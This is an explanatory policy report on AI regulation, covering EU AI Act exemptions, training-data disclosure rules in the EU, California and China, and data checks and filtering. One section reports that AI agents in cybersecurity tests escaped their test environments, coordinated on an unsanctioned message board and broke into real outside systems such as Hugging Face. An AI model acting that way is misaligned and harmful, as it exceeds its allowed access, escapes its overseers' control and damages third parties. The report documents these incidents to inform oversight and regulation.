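Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameter values it learned, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The case for lighter rules is that outsiders can examine these models and that many of their developers are researchers or small companies. However, the weights don't reveal what was in the training data, so the EU has good reason to require a training data summary even from open-source developers.

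PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the EU exempts developers from the other documentation duties only if their licence lets people use, modify and share the model without commercial restrictions. A developer doesn't qualify if it charges businesses while letting hobbyists use the model free. It also doesn't qualify if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it does so only for security.

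The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If both models in the compute example were released under a suitable free licence, the 70-billion-parameter one would qualify and the 405-billion-parameter one normally would not. This limit makes sense because a developer can't recall published weights, so testing before release matters more. Critics can fairly reply that the limit still depends on compute. A small open model that is unusually good at hacking would avoid the extra duties unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk.

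### The break-ins of summer 2026

AI models have now hurt the public while still in the laboratory. Most product laws begin to apply only when a company puts something on sale, on the theory that a product can't do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

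Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

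Google has reported a similar case, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Three leading developers were affected in one summer, so the problem is hard to treat as one company's carelessness.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development ends when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The current text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines placing on the market as making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. It defines putting into service as supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the developer's "own use in the Union".

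These definitions favour the companies, because OpenAI did not supply the escaped agents to anyone and nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent entered service by escaping from a test.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That seems to mean a deliberate trial, such as giving a new screener to five employers for a month, rather than an accident like the agents reaching the real world, because the Act describes the plan for such a test as a document that sets out its objectives, duration and geographical scope.

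The Commission has offered three arguments of unequal strength for its authority. An official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but the rule is hard to find in the Act's text.

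The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

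A better argument is that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life. The Commission told Soares that a model's life runs from the start of the large pre-training run until its retirement. If a company later sells the model in Europe, the Commission can ask whether it managed the risks properly during development, including the risk of an escape. The argument is much weaker for a model the company never releases.

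The Commission already seems to be acting on a broad reading. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. The Commission is also preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemption means.

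A reasonable argument for keeping a broad exemption is that a laboratory may run thousands of experiments a year, most of them on models that will never be useful. Paperwork for each would slow all its work, including safety research. A rule could instead apply only to risky tests, such as tests of hacking ability, and require developers to show that the test environment is secure. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the developer had fixed its safety problems.

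### Rules for internal use

Companies test their models before release, but they also use them for their own programming, research and office tasks. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A company may also never release its best model, perhaps using it to help build the next one.

Pistillo, who works at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, argues that the AI Act covers much of companies' internal use of unreleased systems. The Act's phrase "own use in the Union" fits a company whose European staff use its unreleased system. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, a general-purpose model also counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the testing exemption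 ends when staff start using the system for real work.

The Act has a separate exemption for models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly. On his reading, it would cover a small model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw, in controlled conditions, to learn how to detect such flaws, but not a general-purpose model that also helps engineers improve products. He borrows this distinction partly from EU chemicals law, which regulates laboratory-scale research less strictly than product development. But he concedes that scale is a doubtful guide, since some pure science, such as CERN's particle collider, is enormous.

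Two points count against Pistillo's broad reading. First, the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Second, a system that only staff in San Francisco use is not obviously in use "in the Union". Pistillo himself calls the question open.

American state law is clearer about developers' internal use of their models. California requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. From 1 January 2027, New York will require these developers to cover decisions to use a model internally in their safety frameworks, and to report regularly to the state on the risks of such use. If a developer gives a model to its engineers in April and releases it in September, these laws apply during the five months before release, which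 a release-based rule would miss.

The New York and California laws cover only very large harms. New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing at least $1 billion in damage. California's definition is similar. A developer has to consider whether its model could escape and do that much harm, but a break-in that costs its victim $5 million is far below the threshold.

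The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also covers the period before release. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using it only if the risks are acceptable. The code is broader than the American rules in some ways, but companies can choose whether to sign.

### The AI Act's dates

The National Law Review gives the exact dates for the postponed high-risk duties in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

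| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

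The résumé firm will therefore owe its Colorado customers documentation eleven months before the EU's high-risk duties apply to it, unless the xAI lawsuit prevents this. The EU duties for hiring tools were originally due in August 2026 but were delayed by 16 months. The delay gives developers more time to prepare, but it also means that more European applicants will be screened before the law requires developers to test their tools. If the firm's screener assesses 50,000 Europeans a month, it will assess another 800,000 in that time.

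## Requiring records of training data

Electronic components usually come with a datasheet that lists their operating limits and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for the data used to build AI models. Their datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. A datasheet for the résumé firm's past applications might note that recruiters at three companies rated the candidates, and that the records leave out everyone who withdrew.

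Lawmakers in the EU and California have since made some of these questions compulsory, but they chose different questions and different readers.

### Three legal versions

Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must keep a technical file, which officials can demand but the public can't. Annex IV lists the file's contents, including "datasheets" that describe the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. Article 10 sets a quality standard for the data and requires developers to look for possible biases, identify gaps and state their assumptions about what the data measures. The last duty is useful because it would make a firm that trains on recruiters' ratings record that it treats them as a measure of suitability. Suresh and Guttag's hiring model went wrong by making that assumption.

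In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The summary must cover twelve categories of information (Orr, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026).

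| Field | EU technical file for high-risk systems | EU public summary for general-purpose models | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Officials | Anyone | Anyone |
| Sources | Origin of the data and how the developer obtained and selected it | Large public datasets and most heavily crawled websites by name; little on licensed or private data | Sources or owners of the datasets |
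| Reason for using the data | Suitability for the tool's purpose | Purpose of web crawlers only | How the data serves the system's purpose |
| Amount | Whether there is enough suitable data | One of three size ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| People in the data | Representativeness, biases and gaps | Languages; demographic details only if readily available | No specific field |
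| Personal data | Original purpose of collection | Whether the developer used its own users' data, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Copyright | No specific field | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether any data is protected, bought or licensed |
| Cleaning | Labelling and cleaning methods | Removal of illegal content | Whether the developer changed the data, and why |
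| Synthetic data (made by another AI model) | No specific field | Which models made it | Whether the developer used it |

Only the technical file would help much with the medical tool or the résumé screener, because it is the only record that must cover who is in the data. However, patients and job applicants can't read it.

The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet say how good the files will be, but there are some warning signs. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU who work with data for AI systems, at banks, a health organisation and audit firms among others. They found that the boundaries between technical and legal teams were unclear and that teams tended to deal with data quality reactively, when an audit was approaching. A team that writes its records that late will be reconstructing decisions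 from memory. Interviews with 14 volunteers can't show how common these problems are.

In the public summary, developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the combined size of all the public datasets they used for that type of content. If a developer uses 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 150 billion tokens. A collection of medical papers with 100 billion tokens would only need to be covered in a general description. No developer will have to name more than 33 public text datasets, because 34 datasets at over 3% each would add up to more than 100%.

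A developer that crawled websites itself (downloaded them with an automatic program) must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A company that crawled 3 million domains would list 300,000. A small company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For data licensed from publishers, developers only tick boxes to show that they have licences and which types of content these cover. Developers also report the size of their data in broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 8 trillion would fall in the same range.

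The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. The think tank Open Future had drawn up its own blueprint with precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for weakening the form. The companies do have a case for withholding exact sizes, because a rival that knew both the exact number of tokens and the training compute could use the formula in the previous section to work out how many parameters the model has. It is harder to see what a rival would gain from learning that a developer has a licence with a particular newspaper, and many companies announce such deals anyway.

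AB 2013 also lost detail in the legislature, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). After industry objections, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges instead of exact counts. They also narrowed the bill to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers. But a hiring tool that only scores applicants probably falls outside the final law, because it doesn't generate content.

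### What each aim needs

Lawmakers give many reasons for requiring these records, including privacy, copyright and data quality. Shen and colleagues compare each aim with the least a developer would have to disclose to achieve it. They distinguish five levels of disclosure:

- **Dataset descriptions** cover what the data contains and how the developer processed it.
- **Supply-chain information** covers who collected, sold, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms.
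- **Membership queries** let someone submit a document and get a yes or no answer about whether it is in the training data.
- **Samples** show part of the data itself.
- **Full access** opens up the whole dataset.

The EU summary and AB 2013 stay within descriptions and supply-chain information, which is too little for several of their aims.

| Aim | Least disclosure needed | What the law gives the public |
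|---|---|---|
| Privacy: did the model learn from my data? | Membership query | Whether there is personal information in the data (California) or data from the developer's users (EU) |
| Copyright: did the developer use my work? | Membership query | Whether any data is protected (California); some datasets and websites by name (EU) |
| Quality: did the developer collect and clean the data carefully? | Descriptions and supply-chain information | Short versions of both |
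| Representativeness: does the data match the people the tool will affect? | A large random sample or full access | Languages (EU) |
| Clean tests: were the test questions in the training data? | Membership query | Nothing specific |

The gap is widest for individuals. A person learns almost nothing from being told that a dataset of 10 trillion tokens contains some personal information, because nearly every dataset of that size does. Officials can better judge whether data is representative, since the AI Act separately lets national authorities see the data used to develop high-risk systems.

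The law also doesn't require enough to ensure clean tests, in which a model can't simply remember the answers. A developer's description of how it removed test questions from the training data would give some assurance, but checking for a particular question requires querying the data. Shen and colleagues think the closest existing rule is Article 10's standard that data be as free of errors as possible. That standard would apply only if a regulator counted a test question in the training data as an error, and only to high-risk systems.

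Membership queries also have drawbacks. Suppose a novelist submits a page of her book, and the training data contains a German translation or a scanned copy with a few misread letters. A search for her exact words finds nothing, so she gets a "no" that is literally true but misleading. She can't check the answer without access to the data. The model's output doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can memorise a text and still not repeat it on request, and researchers have shown that models can produce a passage word for word without having trained on that exact passage. Developers worry about cost, and about rivals who could send millions of queries to map a dataset. Limiting the number of queries per person would reduce the risk of mapping.

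Even perfect records would not show that a tool treats people fairly. If a dataset has 900 records from younger patients and 100 from older ones, the developer can give each older patient's record nine times as much weight in training. The two groups then have equal influence, though the dataset still has nine times as many records from younger patients. Shen and colleagues point out that no current disclosure rule covers such choices when developers make them in the training method rather than in the data.

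### One summary, three readers

Suppose a developer fills in the EU form honestly for a model that another company has built into a health chatbot. Its summary includes:

- More than 10 trillion tokens of text, mostly in English.
- Two sources of public data: Common Crawl, which is a free archive of web pages, and a group of smaller datasets described as "scientific and biomedical articles".
- Licensed text, with no publishers named.
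- A private dataset of "clinical notes in English, containing personal data".
- The name of the developer's web crawler and a list of 300,000 domains.
- Conversations from the developer's own chat service.

Suppose a novelist finds her publisher's website on the list but not her own small blog. The developer may still have used the blog. It could be among the 2.7 million crawled domains below the cut-off, or in Common Crawl, whose websites the developer doesn't have to list because somebody else collected them. If the summary identifies the version of Common Crawl, she can look for her pages in that archive, but she won't know whether the developer filtered them out. She has to ask her publisher whether it licensed her novel. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they used content from a particular domain. The most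 practical information she gets is the crawler's name, which she can use to block it from now on.

Suppose a group for people with a rare lung disease learns from a summary of a chatbot's training data that it was trained on clinical notes and users' conversations. The group then knows enough to complain to a data protection authority, or to warn members about what they type into the chatbot. But it mainly wants to know whether the chatbot gives its members good advice, and the summary doesn't show how many of the notes came from people with the disease or how old the notes were. If the chatbot counts as a high-risk system, some of this information should be in its maker's technical file, which the group can't see.

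An official at the AI Office can do more with the summary, such as checking that the developer completed every field, comparing the answers with the developer's confidential documentation and asking which hospital supplied the notes. The AI Office can demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office won't answer the novelist's question, though, because it doesn't check whether developers used particular works.

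### What developers have published in Europe

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Most of the largest developers ignored the form in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI published only a very brief description of the model's training data, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 that November. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, suggests that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

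Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for developers' public summaries of training content in January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, but found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft file that resembled the form but lacked its title. They scored all five documents on 242 measures, such as whether the developer gave a contact address or named its crawler. Each document got full, half or no marks on each measure, and important measures counted for more. The measures cover transparency, meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness, meaning whether people can find and understand it.

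| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik, SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In Microsoft's file, the answer to a question about public data is "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The file earned no marks for the section on crawled data.

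The high scores show that even small organisations can fill in the form properly, but they don't always mean that a reader learns much. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little, so it could score 87% without naming any licensor. The evaluators also counted only the measures that applied to each model. The form is harder to fill in for developers that crawl the web. Bielik's developer did so, and Bielik scored only 51% for usefulness in the section on web crawling.

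Big developers began to publish as enforcement approached. Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted completed forms for eleven models in the months before August 2026, including some from Google, Meta and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin group that hosts Blankvoort and colleagues' project, had found 39 summaries, including some from each of those three companies, and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

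By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, had 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share of models with one had not risen (66% in August, 63% in December). These shares are rough because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. The models without a summary include 14 from Google and four from IBM. IBM came first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a missing summary does not always mean that a company is secretive.

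Most of the new summaries give little detail. In August the lab's typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not say which version, so outsiders couldn't look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawler. Google published one document for a whole family of models that it had trained in different ways. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the form has a section on illegal content. No developer listed the domains it had crawled.

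The AI Office has started to follow up, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for complaints. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission also contacted developers that had not published the form. A company that ignores repeated formal requests can be fined for that alone.

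### How four companies answered California

AB 2013 has no standard form, so companies decided for themselves what an answer should look like. Shen and colleagues compared the first responses.

| Company | Response to AB 2013 | Grades for a recent EU summary (transparency, usefulness) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A short, general description | GPT-6 Astra: C+, D+ |
| Google | One brief statement for all its generative AI services | Gemini 3 Pro: C+, C |
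| Anthropic | The most detailed, with an attempt at every required item | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1: C, D+ |
| xAI | A lawsuit to block the law | Grok 4.5: C, C |

OpenAI listed public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which would describe the training data of almost any large language model. It also said that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its data and that users can opt out. Orr notes that OpenAI did not explicitly tell copyright owners whether it had used their work.

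Google was just as brief, but it did acknowledge that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Its statement covers products as different as Search, YouTube and Gemini, so readers can't tell which kinds of data were used for which product. Anthropic gave some details of how it acquired and processed its data, but still not enough for a writer or a patient to act on. A federal court rejected xAI's challenge in March 2026, and the company has appealed.

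Anthropic gave the most complete answer in California but got a D+ for usefulness in Europe. The EU form requires more specific information, such as domain names, which a well-organised general account doesn't supply.

### The comparison with food labels

Orr calls the current disclosures "transparency theater", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. He argues that longer lists would not solve the problem, because knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why it was included. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers select pages. Research on crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A list of domains would show the result of the selection but not the alternatives the company rejected. Gebru's datasheet starts with the reasons for creating a dataset, but the EU's public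 form mostly omits them.

Supporters of these laws often compare them to nutrition labels, which have a good reputation, but Shen and colleagues found that US food labels have often been inaccurate and weakly enforced. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random checks, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Competitors can sue, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it accused Coca-Cola of misleading customers about pomegranate juice, but lawsuits are expensive and have done little to make labels more reliable overall.

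Training data is harder to check than food. Any laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal, but nobody can recover a full list of training data from a finished model. Companies can also comply with disclosure rules in ways that tell customers less. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because wrongly declaring sesame is less risky for a company than failing to declare it. Similarly, Google's statement that its datasets "may include" protected material protects the company whether or not the datasets contain such material, and doesn't help anyone choose between products.

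Customers may have no real choice anyway. If every model that writes well has trained on copyrighted books, customers won't switch to a competitor after reading this on a label. Shen and colleagues therefore think the laws should serve journalists, researchers and campaign groups, who can interpret a technical record for everyone else, as in the Dublin grades.

Honest disclosure can also be expensive for a developer. Suppose a candid summary makes it 5 percentage points more likely to lose a $200 million copyright case, an expected cost of $10 million. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, though the state attorney general can probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of ten models without a proper summary as one violation, the developer would pay at most $25,000, so staying vague would save it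 money. Private plaintiffs add little pressure, because they must show that the missing disclosure cost them money and they can't collect the penalties. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, which could make disclosure the cheaper choice if the AI Office is willing to impose it.

Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure rule have a clear aim, a standard form, one responsible agency with enough staff, and penalties in proportion to the violation. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest improving the EU form with more structured questions and guidance on what a good answer contains, and putting all the summaries on a central website. The website would cost little and would make the summaries easier to find. The researchers had to hunt for them, even though the law requires companies to make them public.

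The record so far partly supports this reply. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI published EU summaries only around the time enforcement began, which suggests that a named enforcer matters. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all responded to AB 2013 early on, with no agency to make them. They may have done so because a few general paragraphs seemed enough to comply.

Revising the Commission's form would help only where the form itself is inadequate. It doesn't require developers to name the publishers that license data to them, so the novelist can't learn anything from that section unless the Commission changes it. The form already requires a list of crawled domains, which developers left out, so a revision wouldn't fix that omission. No public summary, however detailed, will tell her whether a particular novel is in the data. For that, the Commission would have to require developers to answer requests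 about individual works. It currently only advises them to answer requests about websites.

The AI Office could start with omissions that take no technical expertise to spot, such as a missing domain list, an unnamed crawler or an unspecified Common Crawl version. Website owners need this information to find out whether a developer took their pages and to stop it from taking more.

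## Checking the data itself

A developer may honestly record that it removed all illegal images, without knowing that its filter missed some. Regulators can therefore require someone to examine the data itself by reviewing a random sample, matching files against lists of known illegal material, or comparing the people in the data with the people the tool will affect. They can also order developers to filter out certain content before training.

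### China's numerical limits

China has the most quantitative rule of this kind. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard for companies that offer generative AI services to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is based on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a 2024 technical document under which companies submit a safety assessment when they register a service with the authorities.

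Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It must sample the data again after collection, with the same limit, and must also filter all of its training data.

| What somebody checks | Amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
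| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of no set size | At most 5% harmful |
| Each type of training data (text, images, audio, video), by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Each type of training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
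| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 5% and 90% limits are in the main text. The other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods, so a company could presumably defend a different method. The risky questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the company updates every month.

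The standard lists 31 types of harm, 29 of which apply to training data. It classes eight as violations of "socialist core values", including terrorism, pornography, false information, inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven cover violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply only to a model's output.

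All 29 types count equally towards the 5% limit. A news site would be excluded if 6% of its articles criticised the government in a forbidden way, while a site with 4% pornography could stay if the company filtered out the pornography. Companies can't pass by making a model refuse every political question, because some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system. Another country could copy the sampling method and write its own list of harms.

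In one check, an assessor samples at least 4,000 items for personal information. The company needs consent or another legal basis for every item that contains any, not just a set percentage of them. It is hard to see how a model trained on the open web could pass.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they probably consider most of it achievable. But CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

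### What a random sample can find

Random samples are good at measuring common problems. Suppose 5% of a developer's text is harmful. A sample of 4,000 items would contain about 200 harmful ones, but the 96% pass mark allows only 160, so the developer would pass less than 1% of the time. This is true whether the whole dataset has a million items or ten billion.

The limit for each source is easier to evade, because the standard sets no sample size for it. Suppose 10% of a website's pages are harmful, twice the limit. A company that checks only 20 pages has a 39% chance of finding at most one harmful page and keeping the site, while a company that checks 1,000 pages has almost no chance of keeping it. The suggested audit may not reveal the problem, because the assessor reads a tenth of the company's own records of these checks and doesn't sample the websites again.

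Pass marks also allow a lot of harmful material in a large dataset. A dataset of 1 billion images can contain 40 million harmful ones and still meet the 96% mark.

Sampling fails almost completely when the content is rare. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an index of online pictures and captions that developers had used to train image generators. Over 1,000 were later confirmed, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023). The index covered about 5.8 billion images, as Fortune (2023) reported. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one of the suspected images is:

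1 − (1 − 3,200 / 5,800,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.2%

An inspector would need to sample about 5.4 million images to have a 95% chance of including even one suspected image. Looking through them at ten seconds per image would take 15,000 hours, and more than 3,000 suspected images would still be in the data.

Sampling is also unlikely to reveal sabotage, because a few hundred planted documents can affect a model's behaviour. The Chinese standard separately requires companies to regularly inspect their models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

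### Matching files against lists

In list matching, software converts every picture in the dataset into a short code, called a hash, and looks for it in a database of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a copy that somebody has resized or slightly altered. Nobody has to look at the pictures, which matters because most American institutions may not legally view abuse images, even to verify them, according to a news article stored in the AI Incident Database.

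Matching can find only images that are already on a list. To search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), Thiel (2023) therefore combined both kinds of hash with image-classifying software and a search for similar pictures. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reports many hundreds of known images, as well as new ones that outside organisations verified.

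The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking all future image datasets against known lists of child abuse material. A regulator could make this compulsory, but the check has to cover the developer's own copy of the data. LAION distributed an index and took it down after the study, but this did not remove the copies developers already had. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Outsiders could not verify this from the public index.

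Removing known illegal images doesn't stop a model from producing new ones by combining what it learned from pictures of children and from adult sexual content. Child-safety organisations therefore advise developers to remove images of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well filtering pictures of children out of training data works. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures, so it would miss 3 million in a dataset containing 50 million. The researchers then trained image models on filtered data and tried to make them produce a child wearing glasses, as a lawful stand-in for abuse images. They needed at most 12 prompts to succeed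 with high probability. The filtering also made the models worse at showing harmless things such as playgrounds.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps a model's weights private, and none when it publishes them, because users can then retrain the model on pictures of children. Their tests used a stand-in for abuse images, which is an imperfect guide to how hard real ones would be to produce, but regulators still shouldn't treat the filtering as enough on its own.

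### Comparing the data with the people

For hiring and medical tools, the more useful check is whether the data represents the people the tool will affect. The AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems but sets no numerical threshold. The practitioners Wang and Groth interviewed wanted to know which checks would count as sufficient evidence.

A regulator could ask developers to compare each group's share of the data with its share of the people affected. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients are over 75, but only 6% of the training records come from patients that old. The group has a fifth of the records it would have in a representative dataset. A rule might require developers to explain any ratio below a half.

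The developer also has to check combinations of groups. A dataset of 1,000 patients could include 500 women and 300 people over 75, but only 20 women over 75.

A common objection is that balanced data is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair tool. The labels may still be biased, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of a hiring model that kept favouring men after its developer added more data about women. Balance is also unnecessary when the differences between people don't matter for the task. A tool that learns to detect broken wrists mostly from men's X-rays may work equally well for women, so a strict quota could make its developer pay for thousands of extra X-rays that don't improve it.

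Supporters of these checks can reply that testers need enough cases from a group to know whether a tool works for that group. Suppose a tool misses 15% of tumours in older patients. In a test on 20 older patients with tumours, there is a 4% chance that it misses none. With 200 such patients, the measured rate will usually be between 10% and 20%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

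The objection is therefore strong against quotas for training data but weak against minimum numbers for test data. Comparing the training data still takes little effort and can give a warning while the developer can easily collect more. It works best as a reason to test particular groups more closely, using the fairness measures in the next section.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Regulators may also want developers to remove lawful text that could help someone do serious harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in whether the researchers had filtered the training data.

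The filter began with a list of terms taken from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats. Software flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main dataset. The milder version did the same in the main training stage. In the final stage, it passed flagged documents to a second model, which checked whether they were really about dangerous topics and kept almost half of them. This two-step filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

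The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology related to such threats. When they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing four options, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't measurably decline. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after training.

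Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination withstood both retraining and dangerous information supplied to the model. The study used fairly small models and harmless stand-in questions, so it doesn't measure how much filtering would hinder a real attacker.

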